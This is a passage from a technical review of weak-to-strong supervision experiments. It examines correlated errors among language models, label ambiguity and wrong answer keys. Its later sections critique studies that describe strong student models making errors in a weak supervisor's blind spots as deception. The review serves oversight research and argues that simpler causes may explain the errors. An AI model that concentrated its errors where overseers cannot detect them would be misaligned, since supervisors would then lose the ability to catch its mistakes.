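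A single set of question difficulties can fit both people and language models only if both find the same questions relatively hard. In the Rasch model, a change in ability makes every question easier or harder but never changes their order of difficulty. That order differs between people and language models, so no single set fits both. Wang and colleagues likewise describe difficulty as a relation between the question and the test-taker, and note that it can differ between school grades.

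"Shared difficulty" is therefore a more accurate term than "intrinsic difficulty", provided that researchers say which models share it. Properties that belong to the question alone, such as length, predict difficulty poorly. Calling difficulty intrinsic also encourages researchers to mistakenly treat a leaderboard's difficulty scores as if they applied to any student and supervisor. Two models trained on similar text may share a gap in their knowledge that most models in the pool do not have.

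### Disagreement about harmlessness

Researchers need several independent judgements of the same input to measure its ambiguity, because an error rate against a single recorded label cannot distinguish hard inputs from ambiguous ones.

Many safety experiments take their labels from HH-RLHF, a dataset collected at Anthropic and described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). For the harmlessness part, crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful responses and chose the more harmful of two, deciding for themselves what counted as harmful. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of about 320 comparisons, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

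That figure is an imperfect estimate for harmlessness, because the comparisons also included helpfulness judgements and Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was unusually poor. However, they had already excluded pairs for which the crowdworker had only the weakest preference.

Suppose that researchers and crowdworkers are interchangeable judges and that the majority view among such judges is the right answer. At 63% agreement, a student that always gave the majority view would still count as wrong on between 25% and 37% of the comparisons. The figure is 25% if judges split in the same proportion on every pair, and 37% if they are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest.

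*Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) checked labels directly and found a similar result. Three experienced annotators relabelled 80 harmlessness pairs and 80 helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF, and their majority verdict reversed the original label in 25% of cases. Agreement between annotators is somewhat higher in other datasets. It was 66.5% for safety judgements in *Safe RLHF* (2023) and about 73% for the general preferences that OpenAI collected for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

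One reason for the disagreement is that many comparisons offer no good option. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) classified responses that HH-RLHF records as the less harmful of a pair. They judged 44% to be still harmful and another 45% to be harmless only because the model had failed to give a useful answer. Only 12% were what they would expect of a harmless assistant, such as a refusal with an explanation.

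The amount of ambiguity also depends on the judges and the inputs. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that removing annotators who judged inconsistently changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators disagreed about which response was better on about 39% of pairs in one general preference dataset and 24% in another.

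Contested labels tend to be more common among inputs that a model gets wrong. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators reviewed safety-dataset prompts that a strong classifier had apparently misclassified, and they changed the harm label on 27.5% of them. A blind spot based on the supervisor's errors also selects inputs that a model got wrong.

### Wrong answer keys

Wrong answer keys can produce selective errors even when every question is clear and equally hard. Suppose each question on a test has two possible answers. The supervisor is truly wrong 15% of the time and the student 3%, independently of each other, and 5% of the answer keys are wrong at random. Where the key is wrong, correct answers are scored as wrong and incorrect answers as right.

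| Inputs | Number | Supervisor counts as wrong | Student counts as wrong | Both count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct key | 9,500 | 1,425 | 285 | 43 |
| Wrong key | 500 | 425 | 485 | 412 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,850 | 770 | 455 |

The student appears to err on 24.6% of the inputs that the supervisor appears to get wrong (455 of 1,850) and on 3.9% of the rest (315 of 8,150). The first rate is more than six times the second, even though there is no shared difficulty. In about nine out of ten of the apparent joint failures, both models gave the true answer and the key was wrong. If only 1% of the keys were wrong, the two rates would still be 8.1% and 3.2%.

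Better students' errors appear more concentrated where the supervisor fails. A student that never made a mistake would still be marked wrong on 23.0% of the supervisor's apparent failures and 0.9% of the other inputs, a ratio of 25.

With preference data the effect could be much larger. If a quarter of the labels were reversed at random, the original student's apparent error rates would be 64% and 8%. But real reversals are unlikely to be random. Models trained on annotators' choices may learn some of the annotators' habits and so match some of the reversed labels, which would weaken the effect.

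Randomly wrong answer keys would make errors cluster when researchers use the same key to grade the student and to decide where the supervisor failed. This would happen under Yang and colleagues' definition of the blind spot, which uses the key, but not under Osooli and colleagues' definition, which doesn't. Ambiguity can cause clustering under either definition.

In the example, wrong keys account for 23% of the supervisor's apparent errors. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found a similar share in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. People have relabelled 50,000 of these images, and the relabelling Guo mainly uses shows that 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. The original label is wrong for 28% of the images that one widely used classifier is marked wrong on, and for 61% of those that 66 classifiers are all marked wrong on. Of the images that all 66 are marked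 wrong on, another 26% have a correct label but show several labelled objects. Only 11% are clear cases of difficulty, where the label is correct, there is a single labelled object, and no classifier names anything actually present.

An ImageNet photograph that every classifier misses is thus more likely to have a wrong label than to be hard. Low confidence is an unreliable sign of difficulty for the same reason. Guo ranked images by the classifiers' average confidence in the recorded label, and 58% of the lowest-ranked images had wrong labels. A ceiling model may therefore give a label low probability either because the input is hard or because the label is wrong.

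How far this applies elsewhere depends on the dataset. Kordi and colleagues manually reviewed samples from the hardest tenth of each benchmark and found no systematic mislabelling. In GSM8K they found five wrong labels, less than 4% of that tenth. Having people check the examples after hard ones are selected can also limit label errors. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a classifier misclassified and that people then chose for being clear. Guo estimates that 10% of its labels are wrong, about the same as in ImageNet as a whole.

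Audits of other benchmarks have found high error rates. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) used an automated auditor, which flagged 26.6% of the test answers in a medical calculation benchmark as likely errors. Sometimes the answer key is acceptable but the scoring is too strict. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) reports that, on one test of questions about images, 28% to 48% of each model's apparent errors were acceptable answers that the scoring program rejected.

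An audit's results also depend on which items it covers. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a revised set of questions about long documents, drew its corrections from questions that one system had answered confidently but apparently wrongly. Checking such questions is an efficient way to find incorrect answer keys, but it does not give an error rate for the whole benchmark. In about 95 other cases, a capable system disagreed with the key but the reviewers could not prove the key wrong, so those questions might be hard, ambiguous or faulty.

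An audit for a test of selective errors should apply the same checks inside and outside the blind spot. If researchers check only the student's apparent errors in the blind spot, they will remove false errors there but not elsewhere, which will make the student's errors look less concentrated in the blind spot than they are. They should also check answers that match the answer key, because a real mistake can match a wrong key.

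## How much shared error among language models difficulty explains

Public leaderboards record how hundreds of language models answered the same questions, so researchers can compare the models' shared errors with what difficulty predicts. Early studies of these records found a great deal of shared error beyond their baselines, which ignored difficulty. Adding difficulty to the baseline removed most of this excess, although difficulty may not be the real explanation for all of that reduction.

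### Agreement beyond chance and accuracy

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. They used answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on Hugging Face's leaderboard, and from 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. On HELM, pairs of models agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had guessed evenly among each question's three wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% for even guessing.

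Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after they controlled for company and architecture. Their regression for HELM predicts agreement of about 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. The corresponding figures for Hugging Face are 40% and 45%.

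Uniform guessing among the wrong options gives a low baseline for agreement, because wrong options are rarely equally tempting. Suppose one wrong option attracts 70% of the models that miss a question, and the other two attract 20% and 10%. Two of these models choosing independently will agree 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²), compared with 33% under uniform guessing. Errors in the answer key also raise agreement, especially between able models. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores differences in difficulty between questions and in plausibility between wrong answers.

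The measure is also little use for studying a supervisor's blind spot. It covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it ignores how often they fail together. Many weak-to-strong tasks have only two possible answers, so two models that are both wrong must agree.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured agreement on all questions and corrected it for accuracy:

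similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

On a two-option test, expected agreement is the probability that two independent models with the same accuracies are both right or both wrong. If each model is 90% accurate, expected agreement is 82%. The full measure, CAPA, also uses the probability each model assigns to each option, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. A score of zero means two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would.

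Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity between models rose strongly with accuracy on both benchmarks. They warn that if this trend continues, AI supervisors will increasingly share the blind spots of the models they supervise.

However, correcting for accuracy does not correct for difficulty. The expected agreement is what two models would show if every question were equally hard. Suppose instead that difficulty varies, and that two models find each input equally hard but err independently once the input is fixed. On a two-option test, their similarity without the probabilities is

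Var(θ) / (E[θ] × (1 − E[θ]))

where θ is again the probability of an error on each input. This is positive whenever difficulty varies. The table applies the formula to the earlier test with 6,000 easy, 3,000 medium and 1,000 hard inputs.

| Error rates on easy, medium and hard inputs | Accuracy of both models | Similarity from difficulty alone |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 50%, 80% | 65% | 0.18 |
| 5%, 30%, 70% | 81% | 0.27 |
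| 1%, 10%, 50% | 91% | 0.26 |
| 0.1%, 2%, 30% | 96% | 0.22 |

Difficulty alone can therefore make similarity rise with accuracy, at least among models that still fail on many questions. In this example, the trend reverses once models become very accurate, so difficulty does not guarantee a rise.

Goel and colleagues addressed this objection by grouping questions by the share of models that answered correctly. Average similarity was nearly the same in every group and slightly higher for the hardest questions, so they concluded that difficulty was not a significant confounder. The result suggests that difficulty is not the whole explanation, since similarity persisted among questions of roughly equal difficulty. But they averaged over models of all accuracy levels, so the check does not show whether similarity still rises with accuracy when difficulty is fixed. CAPA also rises when models choose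 the same wrong option, and grouping questions by overall difficulty does not remove this effect.

### Adding difficulty to the baseline

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, built difficulty into the baseline itself. "Monoculture" is the researchers' term for separately trained models behaving more alike than they should. Their null hypothesis is an item response model slightly richer than the Rasch model:

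P(model j is right on item i) = Φ(aᵢ × sⱼ + dᵢ)

Here s is the model's ability, and d is how easy the item is, so a lower d means a harder item. The discrimination a sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Under the null, models succeed or fail independently of each other once s, d and a are fixed.

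After fitting the formula to the models' answers, Jo and colleagues calculated a residual for every model and item by subtracting the predicted probability of success from the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). If a model had a 90% chance of getting an item right, its residual is 0.1 if it succeeds and −0.9 if it fails. They then subtracted each model's average residual and correlated the residuals of each pair of models across all items. A clearly positive correlation means that the two models succeed and fail together more often than their abilities and the items' difficulty predict. This correlation corresponds to the covariance that remains once the input is fixed, which is the term that shared influences added to the formula for joint failure.

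They used much the same leaderboards as Kim and colleagues, with 72 models on 14,042 HELM questions and 451 models on 11,994 Hugging Face questions. They compared four baselines: the two from the earlier studies, an item response model with every difficulty parameter d set to zero, and the full model. The three baselines without difficulty left substantial positive correlations. Including difficulty greatly reduced the correlations, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

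In the main analysis, each item was a question paired with one of its answer options, so a HELM question supplied four items. A model got an item right if it chose the option when it was correct or didn't choose it when it was wrong. This made the comparison with the earlier measures fairer, but a wrong option that many models choose then counts as a difficult item, so the null can attribute errors from popular misconceptions to difficulty. The results changed little when each item was a whole question.

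This seems to contradict the conclusion of Goel and colleagues that difficulty matters little. Part of the disagreement may come from how finely each analysis adjusts for difficulty. Grouping questions by difficulty ignores the differences that remain within each group and between wrong options, while the item response model gives every question or option its own difficulty. The finer adjustment removes more of the effect of difficulty, but it can also remove more of the shared error that has other causes.

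### When real dependence counts as difficulty

Suppose a pool consists of 20 near-copies of one model, which all get the same questions right and wrong. An item response model will rate the questions they get right as extremely easy and the others as extremely hard. Its predictions will be close to 1 or 0 and nearly always correct, leaving almost no residual error to correlate. The copies will appear independent because the item response model attributes their shared failures to difficulty.

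Jo and colleagues demonstrated this in a second experiment. They trained 57 simple models to predict from census-type data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees and can be expected to make similar mistakes. When the researchers estimated difficulty from the random forests alone, the residual correlations among them looked like noise. Correlations among the same forests appeared once the estimate also included two logistic regressions and 15 small neural networks. OpenAI's models on HELM followed the same pattern. They showed little visible dependence when difficulty was estimated from OpenAI models only, and more as other companies' models were added.

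This happens because the fit adjusts each item's d to match the number of models that got the item right, so the residuals on any one item nearly cancel out across the pool. If the residuals of 72 models cancelled exactly and varied by the same amount, the average correlation between pairs would be −1/71, or about −0.014, however much the models had in common. An average close to zero is therefore weak evidence that models err independently. Differences between pairs are more informative, for example if correlations remain well above zero for pairs from the same developer but fall below zero for pairs from different developers.

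Making the pool of models more varied can also make the estimates of difficulty worse. In the last step of the income experiment, Jo and colleagues added 25 artificial models, each with a fixed chance of success that was the same for every person in the data, so every input was equally hard for them. Adding enough of these models to a real study would make the difficulty estimates more similar across inputs, and failures on inputs that are hard for the other models would then look like dependence.

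The right pool of models depends on the question. In a study of monoculture, a knowledge gap that all OpenAI models share is part of the phenomenon and should not be counted as difficulty. In a test of whether a student's errors are selective because of its supervision, a gap that the student's base model already had belongs in the null, since the supervisor did not cause it. A pool of retrained ceiling models is narrow, but it suits this test because difficulty estimated from it includes those gaps.

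### A null hypothesis that fits anything

Jo and colleagues prove that for any pattern of successes and failures among any number of models, some set of hidden properties of the questions makes the models independent. The proof is short. Suppose the earlier supervisor and student produce these results on 10,000 questions.

| Type of question | Number | Supervisor's chance of error | Student's chance of error |
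|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 443 | 100% | 100% |
| Only the supervisor wrong | 1,457 | 100% | 0% |
| Only the student wrong | 417 | 0% | 100% |
| Both right | 7,683 | 0% | 0% |

These four types can be treated as four kinds of difficulty. Each type determines whether each model fails, so the models' errors are independent given the type, and the four types reproduce the data exactly. The same would be true if the student had copied all 443 errors from the supervisor. For *m* models, 2 to the power of *m* types are always enough.

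Nobody would propose this null in practice, but a series of more plausible nulls can approach it. A multidimensional item response model gives each language model several abilities, such as mathematics and reading, and lets each question draw on them in different proportions. Adding a dimension never worsens the fit. A further theorem shows that if a series of increasingly flexible nulls can approximate the data as closely as desired, the residual correlations between language models shrink towards zero. Jo and colleagues fitted item response models with between one and 64 dimensions to both leaderboards, and the residual correlations did approach zero.

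Analysts can make the correlations vanish by adding enough dimensions, whether or not the models influenced each other, and can favor a finding of excess dependence by stopping early or leaving out difficulty altogether. Since goodness of fit cannot settle how flexible the null should be, researchers need to decide this before they examine the errors, along with which models and questions they will use to estimate difficulty. Jo and colleagues similarly recommend choosing the null on theoretical grounds, by asking which sources of agreement it should account for, and then checking whether the result holds under several reasonable nulls.

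Difficulty is still testable despite the theorem. A null hypothesis with one ability per model and one difficulty per question, estimated from models outside the experiment, makes definite predictions that the errors of a student and its supervisor could contradict. The theorem applies to the more general claim that some unspecified property of the questions explains the errors, which no data on right and wrong answers could refute.

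The Hugging Face data show how theory can help decide what belongs in the null. When Jo and colleagues fitted two abilities per model, the models formed two clusters that did not correspond closely to overall accuracy. The clusters seemed to follow the models' contributors, families and development pipelines, and differences in accuracy between subjects did not explain them. The second ability would have been a reasonable addition to the null if, for example, one cluster had been better at mathematics and the other at reading. The researchers concluded that it did not belong in the null, and that some of the dependence in these data is real. On HELM, a single ability that tracked overall accuracy described the models well. The researchers left open whether HELM's models are independent given difficulty or too similar for the dependence to show.

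### Errors in numerical estimates

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) studies the size and direction of models' errors, which right-or-wrong scores don't record. It uses 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Fifteen openly available models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters answered each problem, usually about 350 times per model. The paper measures errors in powers of ten, so an estimate 100 times too high has an error of +2 and one 100 times too low has an error of −2.

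Repeated answers from one model come close to the independent draws in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. After Fortuna and Bertalanič controlled for the problem and for differences in prompts between runs, the remaining errors of two answers were almost uncorrelated (correlations between −0.01 and 0.03). But differences in average error between problems accounted for 91% of the variance in the median model, so averaging 30 answers from the same model reduced the typical error by only 1.7%.

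The models also shared most of these errors with each other. Across the 105 pairs of models, the two models' average errors on each problem had a mean correlation of 0.827. A few problems with extremely large or small answers inflate this figure, and measures that limit their influence give 0.64 to 0.67. All the models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, but the correlations were still between 0.60 and 0.69 after the researchers removed this trend. The mean correlation was only slightly higher for models from the same family (0.833) than for models from different families (0.825).

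Wrong answer keys seem to explain only a small part of the shared error. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 29 problems on which the models largely agreed with each other but differed from the key by a factor of about 30 or more. The researchers could independently check the answers to four of these, and the models were right on all four. Most of the others were badly posed. Removing all 29 reduced the typical size of the models' shared error by 5.3%. The effect on the correlation could be larger, because the flagged problems are those where the models agree with each other but not with the key.

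The study does not identify the cause of the remaining correlation, but Fortuna and Bertalanič suggest knowledge learned from similar text, properties of the problems and errors in the answer key. Difficulty in the ordinary sense is an incomplete explanation, because a hard problem should make every model's estimate less accurate but need not push all the estimates in the same direction. A common misconception or a misleading problem would push them in the same direction. The models were fairly small and could not use extended reasoning, so the figures may not apply to the strongest current systems.

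Models' errors can also be highly correlated because each error is a forecast minus an outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If half of the events happen and two forecasters independently pick probabilities at random between 0 and 1, their errors have a correlation of 0.75 even though their forecasts are unrelated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Spiro interprets this as evidence that the models behave like a single forecaster with some noise, but the figure is weak evidence of anything the models share, and the study doesn't control for how predictable each question was. The Fermi study has a similar problem, since both models' errors depend on the same true answer, but removing the trend with magnitude deals with at least part of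 it.

### A student and its own supervisor

Most of these comparisons pair models that did not train on each other's labels, so they cannot show how often a student repeats its supervisor's mistakes. Where one model did learn from another's outputs, the leaderboard may not record it. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although they knew of no public connection between the two. A result such as "difficulty removes most of the excess" also cannot be assumed to hold in a particular experiment, because it depends on the pool of models, the questions and the null.

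Goel and colleagues also compared students with their own supervisors in weak-to-strong experiments. They paired four supervisors of roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained each pair on 15 two-option language tasks. They measured how similar the two models were before the student learned from the supervisor's labels. Students gained much less accuracy on tasks where they were more similar to their supervisors (a correlation of −0.85). The correlation weakened to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy between the two models.

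They interpret this as evidence that students benefit from knowledge that their supervisors have and the students lack. But similarity depended mostly on the task and varied little between pairs of models. This suggests that similarity partly reflects features of the tasks, such as how unevenly difficulty is spread or how many labels are wrong.

The same experiments give a rough idea of how much of the clustering in a supervisor's blind spot exists without its labels. Goel and colleagues also trained ceiling models and reported each student's accuracy on four groups of test inputs. The group sizes below follow from the reported average accuracies. The supervisor was right on 79.2% of inputs, the ceiling model on 86.3%, and at least one of them on 89.2%.

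| Supervisor | Ceiling model | Share of test inputs | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 76% | 97% |
| Wrong | Right | 10% | 72% |
| Right | Wrong | 3% | 42% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 11% | 12% |

These averages imply that the student errs on about 59% of the inputs that the supervisor gets wrong and 5% of the rest. The ceiling model, which never saw the supervisor's labels, errs on about 52% and 4%. Most of the clustering would therefore occur without any influence from the supervisor, whether because the inputs are hard or ambiguous, their labels are wrong, or both models have the same gaps in their knowledge.

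The student's additional errors in the blind spot, about seven points, are what inherited error would produce. This estimate is approximate because it combines averages over 180 training runs, and it implies a student accuracy of about 84% rather than the reported 82.5%. The supervisor and the ceiling model also learned from the same labelled examples, which may have made their errors slightly more alike. Goel and colleagues dropped three weaker supervisors because training on their labels sometimes made students less accurate. A student is likely to inherit the most errors in those cases, so the estimate may understate how much error a poor supervisor can pass on.

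## Weak-to-strong experiments that report selective errors

Two studies looked for student errors in a supervisor's blind spot and described the ones they found as deception. Yang and colleagues compare each student with a ceiling model, which excludes inputs that are too hard for the student. Osooli and colleagues use no ceiling model, so it is difficult to tell which inputs their students could have got right.

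### Training a student towards conflicting goals

Developers usually train a model towards several goals at once, and progress on one can worsen performance on another. For instance, a model trained to be more helpful may become less harmless. Yang and colleagues asked where such losses occur when a weak supervisor teaches a student harmlessness and a second goal conflicts with it. The supervisor can notice losses on inputs it understands. The worry is that they occur on inputs that only the student understands.

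The experiments used 12,000 comparisons from CAI-Harmless, a revised version of the HH-RLHF harmlessness data. The supervisor and the ceiling model were trained on the first 4,000 comparisons with correct labels. The student was trained on another 4,000 with the supervisor's labels, and the last 4,000 were used for testing. The models were four sizes of GPT-2 and two larger OPT models, the biggest with 6.7 billion parameters. For each pair of responses, a model gives a probability *p* that the response recorded as harmless is the better one, and its answer counts as correct if *p* is at least one half.

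Yang and colleagues trained three versions of each student. In the table, *w* is the supervisor's probability for the harmless response, and CE(*p*, *w*) is the cross-entropy loss, a penalty that is lowest when *p* equals *w*.

| Version of the student | Training loss |
|---|---|
| No conflict | CE(p, w) |
| Explicit conflict | CE(p, w), plus 0.5 × CE(p, 0) whenever p is below 0.5 |
| Implicit conflict | CE(p, w), plus the loss on 4,000 correctly labelled helpfulness comparisons |

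A new error is a test input that the no-conflict student gets right and the student trained under conflict gets wrong. A model "knows" an input if it gives the correct answer a probability of at least 0.75. The deception score is then

deception score = (new errors that the ceiling model knows and the supervisor does not) / (all new errors)

All the scores were around or above 0.2, and some exceeded 0.5, especially when the smallest GPT-2 was the supervisor. The score rose as the student became more capable with the supervisor held fixed, and fell as the supervisor became more capable with the student held fixed. The general pattern was the same at confidence thresholds of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85.

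A second set of experiments used preference optimisation, which trains a language model directly to favour one response over another. The student learned only which response the supervisor preferred, not the supervisor's probabilities. Yang and colleagues found similar results with two such methods, SimPO and DPO, and with newer students, including Mistral-7B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. A small test with honesty as the main goal and 400 comparisons per split also gave positive scores.

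### What the ceiling model rules out

The score counts an error in its numerator only if the ceiling model is confident of the recorded answer and the no-conflict student is right. The first condition excludes inputs that were too hard for the strong base model. It should also exclude most ambiguous comparisons and wrong answer keys, since a model trained on correct labels will seldom be confident of the recorded answer to those. The second condition excludes errors that a student inherits even without a second goal. Shared difficulty in its plain form, where the same input is hard for both models, therefore cannot explain the errors in the numerator.

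However, the score ignores the student's margin, and an example from Yang and colleagues shows why this matters. A user asks for ways to steal electricity from a utility company. One response lists methods, and the other suggests legal ways to get affordable energy. The supervisor was GPT-2 and the student was Mistral-7B, trained with SimPO and an implicit conflict.

| Model | Probability for the harmless response |
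|---|---|
| Supervisor | 0.43 |
| Ceiling model | 0.99 |
| No-conflict student | 0.53 |
| Student under conflict | 0.30 |

The comparison was easy for Mistral-7B after training on correct labels. But the student trained on GPT-2's labels was barely correct before the second goal was introduced, so a modest shift was enough to make it wrong.

Yang and colleagues treat any positive score as a sign of deception. They argue that losses should appear first on inputs that neither model knows and last on inputs that only the strong model knows. That order would make sense if the student were as confident as the ceiling model. The student in the electricity case was much less confident, so there is little reason to expect its losses to appear last on inputs that only the strong model knows.

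### Thin margins as a rival explanation

New errors could cluster in the blind spot even if the second goal lowers the student's confidence in the harmless response by a similar amount on every input. This would happen if the no-conflict student already has smaller margins in the blind spot than elsewhere, because the same drop in confidence would then flip more answers there.

This explanation is closer to inherited error than to shared difficulty. The input is hard for the supervisor but not for the student's base model, and it becomes borderline for the student because the supervisor's labels give little help.

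In the electricity case, the conflict cut the odds in favour of the harmless response from 1.13 to 0.43, a factor of 2.6. The same cut would lower a probability of 0.90 to 0.77, so the answer would still be right. Only inputs with a starting probability between 0.50 and about 0.72 would flip.

There is good evidence that a uniform push flips mainly answers with thin margins. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, asked models yes-or-no questions about images, with and without an unrelated passage of text. They measured the margin as the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", and found that the passage changed it in a regular way:

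new margin ≈ a × old margin + b

For the two models with detailed fits, *a* was between 0.48 and 0.62 and *b* between −0.92 and −1.61. The passage thus shrank every margin by roughly the same factor and pushed every answer towards "no". Answers flipped less often as the original margin grew. The push came from added text instead of further training, but it shows how a general shift can produce errors in one region.

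Changes to the model itself have a similar effect on some tasks. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied questions that an older model answered correctly and its successor got wrong. They compared these with questions that both models answered correctly, in randomly chosen pairs. On the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, the older model had been less confident of the question its successor got wrong in 74% to 84% of pairs, depending on the update, compared with 50% expected by chance. The figures were 54% to 70% in mathematics and 44% to 70% in programming.

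Choosing between two responses is more like multiple choice than programming, so margins probably matter in the experiments by Yang and colleagues, though they are unlikely to account for every flip. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on French text with small changes and also found, in all six, the most flips among the quarter of answers with the smallest margins. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) proposes preserving margins during training to prevent negative flips.

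The evidence for the second assumption is less direct. In the first set of experiments, students could learn uncertain answers from the supervisor's uncertain labels. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the same dataset, also in splits of 4,000, to study calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It proved that the more closely a student imitates its supervisor, the closer their calibration errors must be. But calibration error is an average, so a student could match its supervisor's without being unsure of the same inputs.

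Preference optimisation gives students no probabilities to copy, so thin margins would have to come from wrong preferences or too little useful training. This is plausible because students trained by the two smallest GPT-2 models in that setting were less accurate than their supervisors. Comparing the no-conflict students' margins inside and outside the blind spot would test the assumption directly, but the published results do not include those margins.

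### Why the score grows with capability

Yang and colleagues considered a simpler reason for the rise in the score. A stronger ceiling model knows more inputs, so the region that the score counts becomes larger. Using the largest GPT-2 as supervisor, they plotted the score beside the region's share of the test set and found that the score grew faster than the share. They concluded that the score probably rose mainly because stronger models are more likely to deceive.

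The margin explanation also predicts that the score will grow faster than the region. The invented example below covers 3,600 inputs that two no-conflict students both get right. "Sure" means a probability of at least 0.75 for the correct answer. The second goal cuts the odds by the same factor on every input, so the flip rate in each row is the share of inputs whose margins are thin enough to flip.

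| Inputs | Weaker student: number | New errors | Stronger student: number | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling model and supervisor sure | 2,500 | 50 (2%) | 2,500 | 25 (1%) |
| Only ceiling model sure | 700 | 140 (20%) | 850 | 170 (20%) |
| Only supervisor sure | 100 | 20 (20%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Neither sure | 300 | 90 (30%) | 150 | 45 (30%) |
| All | 3,600 | 300 | 3,600 | 260 |

The region known only to the ceiling model grows from 19% to 24% of these inputs, while the deception score rises from 0.47 to 0.65. Each input in the region is as likely to flip as before. The score rises faster than the region grows because the stronger student makes fewer new errors elsewhere. It has wider margins where the supervisor's labels are confident, and its base model has low confidence on fewer inputs. As with ordinary clustering, the share of errors in the blind spot can rise with capability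 even when the student's behaviour there doesn't change.

To show that stronger students are more prone to fail in the blind spot, researchers would need to measure the flip rate per input in that region and compare inputs with similar student margins. Yang and colleagues plot individual inputs, and the new errors visibly move towards the region as students become stronger. But the charts' axes are the supervisor's confidence and the ceiling model's confidence, so they don't show the student's own margin.

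Yang and colleagues' experiments with intermediate models fit both explanations. When the supervisor first trained a medium-sized model, which then trained Mistral-7B, the scores were consistently lower than with direct supervision. They suggest that the intermediate model could handle some inputs that the original supervisor could not, which made deception harder. Better labels from the intermediate model could equally have widened Mistral-7B's margins on those inputs.

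### Training only on confident, correct labels

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the student was learning the supervisor's limits from its poor labels. They removed every training example on which the supervisor gave the correct response a probability below 0.75. The student then trained only on correct, confident labels, along with an equal number of helpfulness examples. In this experiment, which used SimPO and an implicit conflict, the filter did not effectively reduce the scores. They inferred that students must detect the supervisor's limits in some deeper way, perhaps from how the remaining examples are spread across subjects.

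This result counts against one version of the margin explanation. If margins were thin only because the student had learned from wrong or uncertain labels, removing those labels should have widened the margins and lowered the score. The result also weakens the case that the student directly copied the supervisor's mistakes, since the filtered data contained none.

A different version predicts that the score will persist. The filter removes the training examples that most resemble the blind spot, so the student has to generalise from inputs that were easy for the supervisor. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that students can learn to answer inputs on which the supervisor lacks confidence, even when training leaves those inputs out. That could explain why the no-conflict student gets such inputs right at all, though its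 margin on them could still be narrow.

Yang and colleagues also tried keeping all the examples but giving less weight to uncertain ones, multiplying each loss by |2*w* − 1|, where *w* is the weak label. A label of 0.6 then gets a weight of 0.2, and a label of 0.9 gets 0.8. This also had little effect on the scores. Like the filter, the weighting reduces training on uncertain inputs, but a confidently wrong label, such as 0.1 when the true answer is 1, still gets a weight of 0.8. The margin explanation therefore gives no reason to expect much improvement.

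### An objective that favours errors in the blind spot

The explicit-conflict loss has a further problem. Its extra term acts only on training examples that the student currently gets wrong, and pushes them further towards the harmful response. Whether the student can recover depends on how strongly the supervisor's label pulls the other way. For a single example with *p* below one half, the two parts of the loss balance at

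p = w / (1 + 0.5) = 2w / 3

If the supervisor's probability is 0.6, the balance point is 0.4, so a student that starts on the wrong side of one half stays there. If the supervisor's probability is 0.9, the balance point would be 0.6, so the student moves past one half, where the extra term switches off, and continues towards 0.9. The dividing line is a supervisor probability of exactly 0.75, which is also the threshold below which Yang and colleagues count an input as unknown to the supervisor.

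With these settings, the loss itself makes wrong answers stable inside the blind spot and unstable outside it. A student could therefore produce selective errors by minimising the loss, without representing the supervisor's limits. The calculation treats each example in isolation, but the student saw each one only once and was scored on separate test inputs. The effect would have to carry over to similar inputs, as training effects usually do. The dividing line also matches the 0.75 threshold only at a conflict weight of 0.5, and at a weight of 0.25 it would be 0.625.

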